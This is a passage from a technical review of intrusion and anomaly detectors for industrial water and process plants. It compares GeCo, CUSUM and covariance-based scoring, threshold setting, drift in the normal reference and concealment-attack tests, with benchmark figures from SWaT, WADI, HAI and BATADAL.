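Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that different methods led on accuracy, on recall and on the scores that take timing into account. A single measure can be misleading. Quantiles had an accuracy of 0.77, but their recall, here the share of attack time flagged, was 0.00 after rounding. The method labelled almost every row "normal", which is correct most of the time but useless for detecting attacks. Lenz and colleagues compared the methods on benchmark data with labelled attacks. A plant owner has no such labels and so cannot find out which method suits the plant.

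### GeCo: equations found by search

Wolsing and colleagues' detector GeCo (*GeCos Replacing Experts*) keeps the readings continuous and still produces a model that an engineer can read. It searches historical data for one short equation per channel, in the state-space form that engineers use for model-based detectors. Writing such equations by hand is difficult even for specialists. Wolsing and colleagues mention a group from Singapore's Public Utility Board that worked on a model of SWaT for months without success.

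GeCo predicts each channel from its own last value and the last values of up to three other channels. It has two templates, one that adds the other channels and one that multiplies them. The additive one is:

x̂ₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + b₀ + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + b₃u₃

Each u is the value of another channel at the previous time step. For each channel, GeCo tries every combination of up to three others in both templates, fits a and the b values by least squares, and keeps the equation with the smallest average squared error. Users don't have to specify in advance which channels are sensors and which are actuators.

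For the first tank at SWaT, with at most two other channels, it found:

levelₜ = 1.0 × levelₜ₋₁ + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

This is the mass balance that Urbina and colleagues wrote by hand. With flows in cubic metres an hour, the level in millimetres and one row per second, 0.192 corresponds to a tank base of about 1.4 square metres. The last term, 0.009, probably reflects noise in the data. An engineer can check this equation against the plant, but not the weights of an autoencoder.

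Experts can add templates for other physical effects to GeCo. When warm water flows into a tank at the HAI testbed, the temperature change depends on the share of new water and on the temperature difference between the new water and the water already in the tank. After Wolsing and colleagues added a template for mixing fluids, GeCo selected the correct channels (the inflow, the tank level and the two temperatures) and fitted the coefficients. Adding a template makes the method less model-free because an engineer supplies the form of the physics, but GeCo still selects the channels and fits the coefficients from data.

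The residual is the absolute difference between the predicted and reported values. GeCo accumulates it over time, separately for each channel, and raises an alarm when any channel's total exceeds its limit.

*Training cost.* The search grows quickly with the number of channels. With t templates, n channels and at most k inputs, GeCo has to fit this many equations:

t × n × (number of ways to choose up to k of n channels)

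For SWaT, with 2 templates, 48 channels and 3 inputs, GeCo's search covered 1.77 million equations and took 15.1 hours on a machine with 128 processor threads. BATADAL took 3.6 minutes because its record is short. WADI, with 122 channels, took almost 47 days. Wolsing and colleagues call this the upper limit of what is feasible and suggest searching only among neighbouring components, though that could exclude unexpected relations. On BATADAL, using 10% of the training data cut the time by 84% and lowered F1 by only 0.002. Once trained, GeCo usually checks a new row in less than a millisecond.

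*Results against learned detectors.* Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with five published detectors on four datasets. Two of these detectors have not been described earlier in this report. SIMPLE combines four basic checks, and TABOR models each signal as a sequence of timed segments and relates it to the actuators.

| Detector | SWaT F1 | SWaT attacks found (of 36) | SWaT false alarms | WADI F1 | HAI F1 | BATADAL F1 |
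|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 0.862 | 31 | 4 | 0.477 | 0.639 | 0.823 |
| SIMPLE | 0.779 | 27 | 18 | 0.498 | 0.547 | 0.472 |
| TABOR | 0.779 | 20 | 27 | 0.266 | 0.087 | 0.127 |
| Feng's mined rules | 0.808 | 31 | 182 | 0.352 | 0.162 | 0.340 |
| Kim's recurrent network | 0.175 | 27 | 36 | 0.205 | 0.060 | 0.096 |
| PASAD | 0.446 | 16 | 14 | 0.195 | 0.053 | 0.291 |

GeCo came first in 23 of 32 comparisons across all datasets and measures. It found every BATADAL attack without a false alarm. These counts exclude alarms within 60 seconds after an attack, since the process may not have recovered yet. On Tennessee Eastman data, GeCo detected all five attacks that Aoudi and colleagues designed to test PASAD, and detected them earlier than PASAD did.

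The comparison probably overstates GeCo's advantage somewhat. Wolsing and colleagues set GeCo's two alarm parameters separately for each dataset. The scaling factor for the alarm limit was 8.02 for HAI and about 1.4 for the other three, so starting at 1.5, as they advise, would have made the detector much more sensitive on HAI. Several of the other detectors were also running on plants they weren't designed for, and some did worse than in their original papers. Feng's rules found 6 of 14 attacks on WADI, while the original paper reported finding all of them. GeCo's lead on SWaT is therefore less certain than the table suggests, but no other detector was nearly as consistent across the four datasets.

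Wolsing and colleagues collected 63 hand-written rules for SWaT from seven sources. They removed 16 that caused many false alarms and 14 duplicates, which left 33.

| Detector on SWaT | Precision | Recall (attack time) | F1 | Attacks found (of 36) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 0.948 | 0.790 | 0.862 | 31 | 4 |
| 33 expert rules | 0.921 | 0.692 | 0.790 | 19 | 3 |

GeCo found many more attacks than the published expert rules, with almost the same number of false alarms. Those rules come from separate papers, some of which covered only parts of the plant, so a team of experts working on a complete set might do better. Still, the result shows that GeCo can match the expert knowledge published so far on SWaT.

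An alarm identifies the channel whose equation failed, and the equation shows which channels it depends on. In one SWaT attack, the attacker increased the reading of a pressure meter in the third stage. GeCo raised alarms for that meter and for the level of the next tank, which narrowed the search to a small part of the plant. Across all attacks, the alarms were on average half a link away from the attacked channel.

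Wolsing and colleagues also interviewed six engineers and consultants from different industries. Each looked at GeCo's alarms for three attacks and one false alarm. They explained 17 of the 18 attack cases correctly, and three of the six recognised the false alarm. The interviews used one simple tank, and the participants came from the researchers' own network, so the results are weak evidence of how operators would manage with dozens of equations in a working plant.

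*Contaminated training data.* GeCo was also fairly robust when Wolsing and colleagues added two attacks to each training record. Its F1 fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 9 on HAI, the worst case.

System identification is a less demanding alternative for large plants, but its models are harder to interpret because their hidden state variables need not correspond to any tank or pump. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes such models with 12 hidden state variables for SWaT and 25 for WADI. These models are also linear approximations around steady operation, so they may fit poorly during start-up or a change of production.

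### A language model as the detector

GeCo still needs a few settings, and process mining needs many more. Lenz and colleagues tested whether a large language model could detect attacks without any settings. They gave process data from SWaT to an unnamed model. Monitoring the whole plant at once needed more than the 96 gigabytes of memory on their computing node.

They then had the model monitor one stage at a time. For most stages it raised alarms almost constantly, so the attacks did not stand out. It did better on the fifth stage, where the readings vary little. Lenz and colleagues could not work out why the model raised a particular alarm, which made it hard to separate true alarms from false ones. They conclude that the approach cannot be used in practice because it needs too much memory and does not explain its alarms.

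That conclusion is fair for their setup, but the paper is short and describes one unnamed model. A larger model, or one that calls ordinary analysis software instead of reading thousands of numbers as text, might do better.

*Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes such a division of work. It combines a digital twin, a running model of the plant, with a language model that must answer in a fixed format. One version used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The test covered four attack scenarios in 1,400 of the almost 450,000 rows of SWaT data, plus a stability check on 10,000 rows. A few false alarms in 1,400 rows could mean hundreds a day in a plant that records every second, so the test is too small to show whether operators could tolerate the detector's false alarms.

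## Turning prediction errors into alarms

Most of the models described so far produce one residual for each channel at each time step. At SWaT this is up to 51 numbers a second, but an operator needs a single yes-or-no answer. The developer has to decide how to combine the channels into one score, how much weight to give earlier residuals, and what score triggers the alarm.

The method used to score a model's residuals can matter as much as the model itself. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, paired ten models with four scoring methods and tested the combinations on seven datasets, including SWaT and WADI. They used a version of F1 whose recall counts the attacks detected instead of the seconds of attack detected. On SWaT, one model's F1 ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6 depending on the scoring method. With the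 best scoring method, all the models but one fell between 0.4 and 0.6. On four of the seven datasets, the scoring method generally made a bigger difference than the model.

The best combination overall used a separate small autoencoder for each channel, so it could not represent relations between sensors. Garg and colleagues note that the anomalies in these datasets mostly appear as departures from a channel's own past behaviour, so the result may not carry over to attacks that disrupt only the relations between channels. In their main comparison, they also set each threshold using the true number of anomalous time points in the test data, which plant operators never know.

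### Single readings and cumulative sums

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a threshold. Because it ignores earlier residuals, a level sensor that reads slightly too low for an hour, at one reading a second, can pass 3,600 tests in a row.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. At each step it adds the size of the new residual and subtracts a fixed allowance δ, and the total never falls below zero:

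Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit and then restarts the total from zero. Suppose a tank's level residuals are in centimetres, the allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 0.9:

| Step | Residual | Excess over the allowance | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The cumulative sum crosses the limit at the fourth step. A single-reading threshold of 1.0 would have missed all four residuals. A threshold of 0.65 would have caught the first one, but it would also raise an alarm for every stray reading of that size. With the cumulative sum, a stray residual of 0.7 raises the total to only 0.2, and an ordinary residual of 0.2 then returns it to zero.

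The cumulative sum can be slower to detect a sudden deviation. A residual of 1.2 would cross the single-reading threshold of 1.0 at once, but it adds only 0.7 to the sum, so the alarm doesn't sound until the next reading.

The allowance has to be larger than the average residual in normal operation. If it is smaller, the total keeps growing while the plant works normally and eventually crosses any limit (Murguia and Ruths, 2017, *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*). With normal residuals averaging 0.3 and an allowance of 0.2, the total would grow by about 0.1 per reading and reach about 0.9 after nine readings. But an allowance that is too large hides real problems, because a deviation that stays below it never accumulates.

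Urbina and colleagues compared the two tests at SWaT. When they falsified the pH reading, both tests raised an alarm. Only the cumulative sum raised one when the acid pump kept running after the PLC had ordered it to stop but reported that it had stopped. In another experiment, a tank's level reading drifted slowly away from the real level. The single-reading test missed this and the tank overflowed, whereas the cumulative sum detected it. False readings that stayed within the limits of both tests went undetected but moved the real level too little to cause an overflow.

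GeCo's running total for each channel is a cumulative sum. Simpler ways to account for past residuals include averaging them over a recent window or using a moving average that gives newer residuals more weight.

### Combining the channels

Residuals come in different units, so detectors usually divide each one by its normal spread before combining them. GDN smooths the scaled residuals over a few time steps and takes the largest. Garg and colleagues instead fit a normal distribution to each channel's past residuals, calculate how improbable the new residual is, and add the results for all channels. Adding them treats the channels' errors as independent, but in a plant one disturbance often affects several sensors at once.

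The squared Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, use half of it as their score:

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r is the list of residuals at one moment. The normal reference consists of μ, the average of the residuals in normal operation, and the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each residual and the degree to which each pair varies together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ makes the score small for combinations of errors that are common in normal operation and large for rare ones.

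Suppose a tank has two level sensors whose residuals average zero, have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, because waves on the surface affect both. For two such sensors the formula becomes:

e = (r₁² − 2 × 0.9 × r₁r₂ + r₂²) ÷ (2 × (1 − 0.9²))

If both sensors read one unit too high, the residuals are (1, 1) and the score is 0.2 ÷ 0.38 = 0.53. If one reads a unit too high and the other a unit too low, the residuals are (1, −1) and the score is 3.8 ÷ 0.38 = 10. Testing each sensor separately would give the same result in both cases, because every residual is one standard deviation from its average. In normal operation the score averages half the number of sensors, which is 1 here.

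Changing how prediction errors are scored can improve detection without any change to the model. Shi and colleagues scored the same GDN residuals from HAI with GDN's style of scoring and with the covariance-weighted score. AUC, the probability that a random attack moment scores higher than a random normal one, was 0.842 with the first and 0.890 with the second, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal time, recall, the share of attack time flagged, rose from 43% to 67%. They used the attack labels to find that threshold, so these figures describe how well each score ranks the readings, not what a plant would achieve.

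The distance can also feed a cumulative sum. Murguia and Ruths do this with the full squared distance. Its average in normal operation equals the number of sensors, so the allowance has to be larger than that.

With dozens of channels, the covariance matrix is hard to estimate and its inverse can be unstable. Shi and colleagues therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. Using the inverse also means dividing by variance, so a modest change in a combination of channels that barely varied in training produces a very large score.

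### Setting the threshold from normal data

If the residuals are normally distributed and independent from one step to the next, the squared distance has a chi-squared distribution, and published tables give the threshold for a single-reading test. For two sensors, half the squared distance exceeds 4.6 in 1% of normal readings. With that threshold, the residuals (1, −1) above would raise an alarm and (1, 1) would not.

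The cumulative sum has no formula for the alarm limit that gives a chosen false-alarm rate, according to *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017), because each total depends on the one before it. Murguia and Ruths approximate the sum as a chain of discrete states and search for the limit that gives that rate.

Their method assumes a linear process with known equations and normally distributed noise. A neural network's residuals seldom come with such guarantees, so developers of model-free detectors usually set the threshold from recorded scores. They run the trained model on normal data held out from training, because errors on the training data tend to be unrealistically small. Bommireddy and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these scores. They note that GDN's developers used the maximum instead, which gives fewer false alarms but lets a single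 odd reading determine the threshold for the whole plant.

A 99th-percentile threshold flags 1% of normal readings by definition. At one reading a second, that is 864 normal readings a day. The number depends on how often the detector makes a decision. A detector that scores separate one-minute windows makes 1,440 decisions a day, so the same 1% gives about 14 false alarms.

Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the average time between false alarms. For a test that decides at every reading, this time, counted in readings, is the inverse of the false-positive rate, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm every 100 readings on average. A cumulative sum needs a varying number of readings to reach a decision, which makes a rate per decision hard to interpret. Operators also know what to expect from a figure such as "one false alarm an hour".

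A threshold for a low false-alarm rate is hard to set from a short record. At one reading a second, one false alarm a day is a rate of about 0.001%. In a week of normal data, only about seven readings would score above such a threshold, so its position would depend on those few values. Extreme-value methods such as SPOT, which Shi and colleagues discuss, instead set the threshold by fitting a distribution to the highest scores and extrapolating from it. SPOT also adjusts its threshold as new data arrive, leaving out the values it has flagged.

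*Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) found that most of the papers it screened use one constant threshold. Such a threshold can flag more or less normal time than intended when conditions differ from those in the record. In the HAI experiment above, Shi and colleagues also set thresholds from normal data alone, aiming to flag 0.5% of normal time. GDN-style scoring flagged 0.51% and caught 38% of attack time. The covariance-weighted score ranked attacks better, but its threshold was less reliable. It caught 72% of attack time but flagged 2.19% of normal time, which is about half an hour a day instead of the intended seven minutes.

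### When the normal reference no longer fits

On SWaT the mismatch was far larger. Shi and colleagues examined the saved residuals of five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. GDN, TranAD and GeCo appeared in the previous section. The other two are FuSAGNet, which combines a learned sensor graph with both forecasting and reconstruction, and NSIBF, which combines a neural network model of the process with a filter that estimates its hidden state.

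They scored all the residuals by the covariance-weighted distance and set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, which should flag about 1% of normal time. On SWaT, GeCo flagged 1.3%. The other four detectors flagged between 78.3% and 80.3% of normal time, or roughly 19 hours a day. They also flagged more than 93% of attack time, but a detector that is almost always in alarm is little help in identifying when an attack is happening.

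The same study tried two remedies. One kept the reference and moved only the threshold, setting it each time to the 99th percentile of scores from a recent 12-hour window. The other also refitted the reference (μ and Σ) once an hour on a 12-hour window. This window ended an hour before the readings being scored. To keep attacks out of the reference, the detector skipped a refit if more than 20% of the previous hour's scores had been unusually high, up to a limit of 24 skipped refits in a row. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of normal time flagged, then the percentage of attack time flagged.

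| Detector on SWaT | Reference and threshold from training | Recent threshold only | Refreshed reference and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 79.6 / 93.3 | 10.4 / 16.4 | 1.3 / 35.1 |
| FuSAGNet | 79.2 / 94.6 | 2.0 / 19.5 | 1.4 / 71.2 |
| TranAD | 78.3 / 93.4 | 2.2 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 7.1 |
| NSIBF | 80.3 / 94.1 | 3.3 / 71.1 | 4.7 / 40.2 |
| GeCo | 1.3 / 68.8 | 0.7 / 16.2 | 1.2 / 5.2 |

NSIBF's main problem was its threshold. Moving the threshold cut false alarms from 80.3% to 3.3% of normal time, and the detector still flagged 71.1% of attack time. Refreshing the reference as well made it worse. GDN and FuSAGNet needed both a new threshold and a new reference. TranAD stopped raising many false alarms but missed almost every attack. GeCo had worked well from the start, and both changes made it much worse.

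Shi and colleagues do not identify the physical cause of the shift, but Turrin and colleagues compared individual sensors and found that SWaT's test period differs a great deal from its training week. GeCo may have been unaffected because it learns short equations between neighbouring steps, such as the mass balance of a tank, which hold at any tank level. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

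**Deciding when to update.** Refreshing the reference helped some detectors and harmed others, so the team looked for a way to tell them apart without attack labels. Their screen splits a recording into one-hour blocks, takes the median score in each, and then takes the median of those medians. It divides the result by half the number of residuals, which is the average score expected in normal operation. A ratio near 1 means that the reference still describes a typical hour. The team recommends keeping the reference if the ratio is below 3 and looking into an update if it is above 10, and makes no recommendation in between.

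GDN scored 0.9 on HAI, about 8,700 on SWaT and 78 million on WADI. The team chose the boundaries of 3 and 10 after seeing these three scores, then applied them unchanged to the other twelve combinations of detector and dataset. None of the fifteen scores fell between 3 and 10.

The table below shows each detector's AUC with the original reference, followed by the change after the guarded hourly updates. An asterisk marks cases where the screen indicated an update.

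| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 (−0.012)* | 0.450 (+0.335)* | 0.889 (−0.054) |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 (+0.073)* | 0.458 (+0.316)* | 0.897 (−0.086) |
| TranAD | 0.428 (−0.037)* | 0.583 (+0.204)* | 0.907 (−0.063) |
| NSIBF | 0.836 (−0.002)* | 0.886 (−0.063) | 0.838 (−0.013) |
| GeCo | 0.887 (−0.369) | 0.675 (−0.097) | 0.865 (−0.003) |

Updating would have lowered AUC for all eight detectors that the screen left alone. Of the seven it selected for updating, four gained AUC and three lost a little. Updating every detector barely raised the average AUC across all fifteen cases, from 0.751 to 0.759, while updating only those the screen selected raised it to 0.809. Without the three GDN cases that had influenced the screen's boundaries, the average was 0.759 with no updates, 0.747 with all updates and 0.805 with only the selected updates.

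The largest gains were on WADI, for detectors that had performed close to chance. Shi and colleagues reproduced 80% to 91% of these gains without a new reference, by replacing each score with its rank among the scores from a recent 12-hour window. On SWaT, the same ranking lowered the AUC of GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD by about 0.2.

The screen has only been shown to work in hindsight. It takes its median over the entire recording, including hours that a running detector would not have seen yet, and a long attack can raise the median just as drift does. All fifteen cases come from the same three datasets. On BATADAL, a check gave no reason to update, and updating changed AUC by at most 0.055 in either direction. On recordings from a distillation plant that runs in short batches, the screen indicated an update in 17 cases; five improved and eight got worse.

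The reference also affects comparisons between models. Shi and colleagues added a small trainable layer to GDN and trained it on normal HAI data, which reduced the prediction error on normal data by 27%. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when each model had a reference fitted to its own residuals, but rose from 0.573 to 0.593 when both used the original model's reference. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to check the alarms again, even if the new model predicts normal operation better.

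### When an update absorbs an attack

If a plant never refreshes its reference, the detector may raise alarms for most of the day, which leads operators to ignore them, but regular refreshes may train the detector to treat an attack as normal.

Suppose a level residual normally averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 metres, and an attack holds it at 0.15 metres for ten hours. That is 15 standard deviations from the original average. Now suppose the detector recalculates the average and standard deviation every hour, without any safeguard, from a 12-hour window that ends an hour earlier. By the end of the attack, nine of the twelve hours in the window come from the attack. The average is then about 0.11 metres and the standard deviation about 0.065, so the attack's residual is only about 0.6 standard deviations from the average. A normal residual of zero is about 1.7 standard deviations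 away and looks more suspicious than the attack.

One attack in SWaT is this long, and it makes up about 70% of the attack time that Shi and colleagues scored. GeCo's AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.518 after hourly updates, which is hardly better than chance. The safeguard of skipping refits made no difference to GeCo or TranAD, but it raised FuSAGNet's AUC from 0.709 with unguarded updates to 0.920, compared with 0.848 with the original reference.

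When the team left this attack out of the evaluation, unguarded updates raised the AUC of the other four detectors on SWaT by 0.125 to 0.328, so whether updating appears to help on SWaT depends largely on this attack.

Garg and colleagues met the same problem in their scoring study. Methods that computed each channel's average error and spread over a moving window clearly outperformed, overall, those that took fixed values from training. On SWaT the window was 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours, which is long compared with most attacks. On one spacecraft dataset, where the average anomaly lasted half as long as the window, the moving reference did worse than the fixed one. A longer window dilutes an attack more but also takes longer to adapt to a real change in the plant.

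### Choosing what to learn from

Some methods update the detector's neural network itself, which makes the choice of readings to train on even more important. M2N2, an earlier method, retrains the whole network on readings it has classified as normal. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026) argue in *CANDI* that this leaves out the most useful readings, the harmless ones that cause false alarms. CANDI looks for readings above the threshold that resemble the hardest normal readings from before deployment. It trains only a small add-on to the network, using these readings and some less extreme ones.

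On SWaT, with a threshold that flagged 1% of normal validation data, F1 was 0.29 without updating, 0.70 with M2N2 and 0.74 with CANDI, so most of the gain came from updating by either method. With a looser threshold of 5%, M2N2 scored slightly higher than CANDI, 0.64 against 0.62. CANDI needed the original network to stay fixed. When Kim and colleagues let the selected readings change the whole network, F1 at the looser threshold fell to 0.22, below the 0.29 of the detector that never updated.

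The selection also lets anomalies through. On data from two servers, about 10% and 25% of the readings that CANDI picked as likely false alarms were real anomalies. Detection still improved on both, but the anomalies were server faults, and no one was trying to get them accepted as normal.

Updating only on normal readings would not solve the problem either. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the labels in nine public datasets to restrict an autoencoder's updates to normal readings. They compared this with a practical rule that accepts any reading scoring below a threshold, using four training configurations and five random starts for each dataset, or 180 settings in total.

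| Outcome compared with no updating | Settings (of 180) |
|---|---|
| Clear gain with both rules | 27 |
| Clear gain only when labels chose the readings | 63 |
| No clear gain with either rule | 90 |

The label-guided updates reduced the network's error on the readings it had just learned from in all 180 settings, but detection got worse in 75 of them. An update that makes the network better at rebuilding normal readings can also make it better at rebuilding anomalies, and detection depends on the difference between its errors on the two.

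SWaT was one of the datasets where clean updates helped. The area under the precision–recall curve, a measure close to average precision, rose in all 20 SWaT settings, by 12 percentage points on average. It barely changed on spacecraft data and fell by about 9 points on data from wearable sensors. Because there are only nine datasets, the share of settings that improve could be quite different on others. The SWaT result agrees with what Shi and colleagues found when they left out the ten-hour attack, that SWaT's normal behaviour has drifted and that following the drift helps as long as the attacks stay out of the data.

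Another approach is to suspend detection while the plant is changing. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) proposes a separate test for lasting changes in the data. When the test finds one, the detector suspends its alarms, retrains on the new conditions and then resumes. The plant has no anomaly detection during that time, and readings alone may not show whether the change came from a new production run or an attack. The paper also suggests using recorded changes in process parameters to schedule retraining, if the plant monitors them. An engineer can check these records against the production plan before accepting the new data as normal.

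## Testing for spatial and temporal consistency

Most of the scores so far come from recorded attacks whose effects nobody tried to hide. A detector can do well on such recordings by reacting to values that were rare in training, without having learned physical relationships such as a tank filling when water flows in. Erba and Tippenhauer devised a test of whether a detector has learned such relationships and tried it on four detectors in their 2020 preprint. The conference version, *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (2022), covers six.

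### Breaking one property at a time

Before testing a detector, they examine how it works and note which kinds of consistency it should check (spatial, temporal or statistical). They then run it on a recording with labelled attacks and measure its recall, which in this section means the share of attack time flagged. Finally, they replace the readings inside the attack periods with false ones that break a particular kind of consistency, leave the normal periods unchanged and run the detector again.

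The replaced readings still contain an anomaly. If a tank's level reading no longer agrees with the flow meters, a detector that checks spatial consistency should keep raising the alarm. If recall drops to nearly zero, the detector is accepting readings that the plant could not have produced. The normal periods stay the same, so the false-positive rate should hardly change. It can shift a little because many detectors score each moment together with the ones before it.

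The tests assume the poorly informed attacker described earlier, who knows neither the physics nor the thresholds.

### What published detectors ought to check

The preprint classifies nine detectors, including two not yet mentioned in this report. The one by Choi and colleagues (2018) protects drones and other robotic vehicles, and the one by Adepu and Mathur (2016) uses process invariants at SWaT.

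| Detector | Basis | Spatial | Temporal | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoudi and colleagues (PASAD) | Regular patterns in one signal | No | Yes | Partly |
| Urbina and colleagues | Autoregression on one signal | No | Yes | Partly |
| Feng and colleagues | Mined rules | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Chen and colleagues | Support vector machine on pairs of snapshots | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Noise of each sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
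| Hau and colleagues | Correlations between pairs of sensors | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Quinonez and colleagues (model-based) | Kalman filter for vehicles | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Choi and colleagues (model-based) | Approximation of a vehicle's control logic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adepu and Mathur (model-based) | Process invariants | Yes | Partly | No |

"Partly" usually means that some statistics affect the score of a test for something else. In PASAD, for example, the signal's mean and spread both affect the result, but neither is tested separately. The entry for Urbina and colleagues refers to their autoregressive detector, but their model-based version does relate several sensors to one another.

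These ratings are judgements, and the preprint is not fully consistent about them. It describes the temporal check in Adepu and Mathur's method as present but lists it as partial in its table. It rates Chen's statistical check as complete in the classification but partial in the closing summary.

### Three of four detectors fail

Erba and Tippenhauer tested PASAD and Chen's classifier as supplied by their developers, and rebuilt Feng's and Urbina's detectors from the published descriptions. The third column of the table below gives the lowest recall when the false readings broke at least one property.

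| Detector | Recall on recorded attacks | Lowest recall in the tests | Properties it did check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD, on SWaT | 0.63 | 0.06 | None |
| Feng's mined rules, on BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.00 | Temporal, in part |
| Autoregression, on BATADAL | 0.28 | 0.00 | None |
| Chen's support vector machine, on simulated SWaT data | 1.00 | 0.77 | Spatial and statistical; temporal in part |

PASAD is designed to follow a signal over time, yet it accepted sequences of readings that no real tank could produce, because the windows they formed were still close enough to the average training window. Its false-positive rate stayed between 0.07 and 0.11, compared with 0.09 on the original data, so the loss of recall did not come from a change in normal periods.

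Feng's rules did poorly on spatial consistency, where they should have been strongest because each rule can link several channels. Recall fell from 0.47 to about 0.01 when the false readings contradicted the genuine ones in only a small part of BATADAL's 43 channels. This can happen because if-then rules cannot flag a combination of readings that meets none of their conditions, however strange it is. For example, "If the inlet valve is open, the inflow is above 0.1" can be broken only while the valve's reading is "open". The rules did better on temporal consistency. Recall stayed at or above its original level when the false readings in part of the channels jumped about in ways the process could not.

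Temporal consistency is the one property autoregression should check, but its results were mixed. For strong violations, recall was 0.31, slightly above the original 0.28. For milder violations, which were still physically impossible, it fell below 0.01.

Erba and Tippenhauer could not reproduce the results that Feng and colleagues published for SWaT and WADI, and got comparable performance only on BATADAL. Their findings on the rules therefore apply to a rebuilt version. PASAD and autoregression each ran on a single sensor, so the tests don't show whether detectors on other sensors would have raised the alarm.

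### Why the support vector machine held up

The version of Chen's detector in this study received three of the simulated tank levels at two moments, 100 time steps apart, so each example had six numbers. It detected every attack pair in the original data, with a false-positive rate of 0.04. When Erba and Tippenhauer made all three levels inconsistent, recall stayed at 1.00. Recall was 0.96 when one level was false and contradicted the others, and 0.77 when two were false. It fell to zero only when every level was false and they all agreed. Erba and Tippenhauer count the detector's temporal check as partial because it missed the jumps where false readings began and ended.

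Chen's classifier differs from the other three detectors in two ways that could explain this. Its input covers several sensors at two moments, and it was trained on abnormal examples as well as normal ones. Erba and Tippenhauer tested both explanations by retraining the classifier with parts of its input removed (ablation) and by training a one-class version on normal data alone.

| Version | Input | F1 on the original data | Recall with inconsistent readings |
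|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | Three levels, two moments | 0.98 | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| Trained on normal data only | Three levels, two moments | 0.93 | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| Without the temporal part | Three levels, one moment | 0.99 | 0.00 in one test, 0.77 to 1.00 in the others |
| Without the spatial part | One level, two moments | 0.99 | 0.00 in all tests |
| Without either | One level, one moment | 0.99 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

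The one-class version was as robust as the original, so the original's robustness did not depend on abnormal training examples. This is useful to plant owners, who seldom have such examples. But the one-class version wrongly flagged 14% of normal data, which would mean more than three hours of false alarms a day in a running plant.

The ablated versions give the clearest evidence in the preprint. On the original attacks, the version that received only one tank level at one moment had a higher F1 than the full detector, so a developer comparing scores alone would have chosen it. But it missed nearly everything in the tests, because a single value is enough to judge whether a level is unusual but not whether it fits the other tanks or its own past. A detector could therefore score well on the recorded attacks after learning almost nothing about the process.

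The evidence for the support vector machine itself is narrower. It comes from a simulator with three sensors, and Erba and Tippenhauer left out attackers who know the detector or can build a copy of it.

### Six detectors on BATADAL

The conference version dropped the support vector machine and added three autoencoders, one fully connected, one with LSTM layers and one with convolutional layers. According to its abstract, the six detectors are "in general susceptible" to false readings that an attacker can create without knowledge of the process. Erba (2023) gives the figures in *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter based on that paper. All six ran on BATADAL, where PASAD and autoregression used the same pressure sensor.

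| Detector | Recall, recorded attacks | Temporal consistency broken | Statistical consistency broken | Spatial consistency broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.00 | Not tested (one sensor) |
| PASAD | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.47 | Not tested (one sensor) |
| Feng's mined rules | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.00 | Missed |
| Fully connected autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Detected |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.00 | Detected |
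| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Detected |

No detector caught all three kinds of inconsistency. Erba credits the LSTM autoencoder with catching two, the most of any detector, although it lost about two fifths of its recall when temporal consistency was broken. The thesis also counts Feng's rules as detecting temporal violations, which is generous because their recall fell by two thirds.

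Statistical consistency was the most common weakness, with five of the six detectors losing almost all their recall when it was tested. PASAD's recall rose, but the readings in that test differed from normal in both mean and spread. Since PASAD measures distance from an average window, it probably reacted to the shifted mean.

The autoencoders were much better at checking spatial consistency. Even when 40 of the 43 channels were false, they kept around 40% of their original recall, because the false channels did not fit the three genuine ones.

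The convolutional autoencoder's results complicate the preprint's explanation for the support vector machine. This autoencoder also received readings from several sensors at two moments, yet its recall dropped to 0.004 when temporal consistency was broken. The LSTM autoencoder, with the same input, still had a recall of 0.37. The ablation showed that the support vector machine needed spatial and temporal information, but a trained model given that information does not necessarily use it.

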